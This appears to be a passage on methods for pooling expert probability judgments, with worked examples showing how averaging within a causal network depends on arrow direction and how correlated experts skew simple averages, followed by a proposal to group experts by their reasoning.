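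Averaging within an agreed network is the easiest method to explain. *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models* (2018) describes a two-stage version that first settles the network's arrows and then pools the matching conditional probabilities. This keeps every independence built into the diagram, but the result can depend on which way the arrows point. Suppose two forecasters both give X a 20% probability. One gives L 40% and X a 40% probability given L. The other gives L 10% and considers the two independent. If the arrow runs from L to X, averaging the tables gives a joint probability of 25% × 30% = 7.5% and lowers the probability of X to 17.5%, although both forecasters said 20%. If the arrow runs from X to L, the joint probability is 9%.

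None of these methods determines how much weight each expert should get. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (Wilson, Farrow and colleagues, 2023) cites studies that found strong correlations between experts' judgments, as expected when experts share evidence. If eight of ten experts rely on the same argument and give a joint probability of 3%, and the other two rely on a different argument and give 13%, the simple average is 5%. Giving the two arguments equal weight would raise it to 8%.

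Wilson and colleagues propose grouping experts by their reasons and using their answers to update a decision-maker's prior beliefs. In tests on 45 earlier studies of continuous quantities, this method scored better than weighting the experts equally. Their model for one-off events pools the probability of one event at a time, so applying it separately to each step of a path to power would lose the covariance between steps. If the correlations in each expert's answers seem to reflect real structure, it would be better to multiply each expert's step probabilities first and then pool the resulting joint probabilities.
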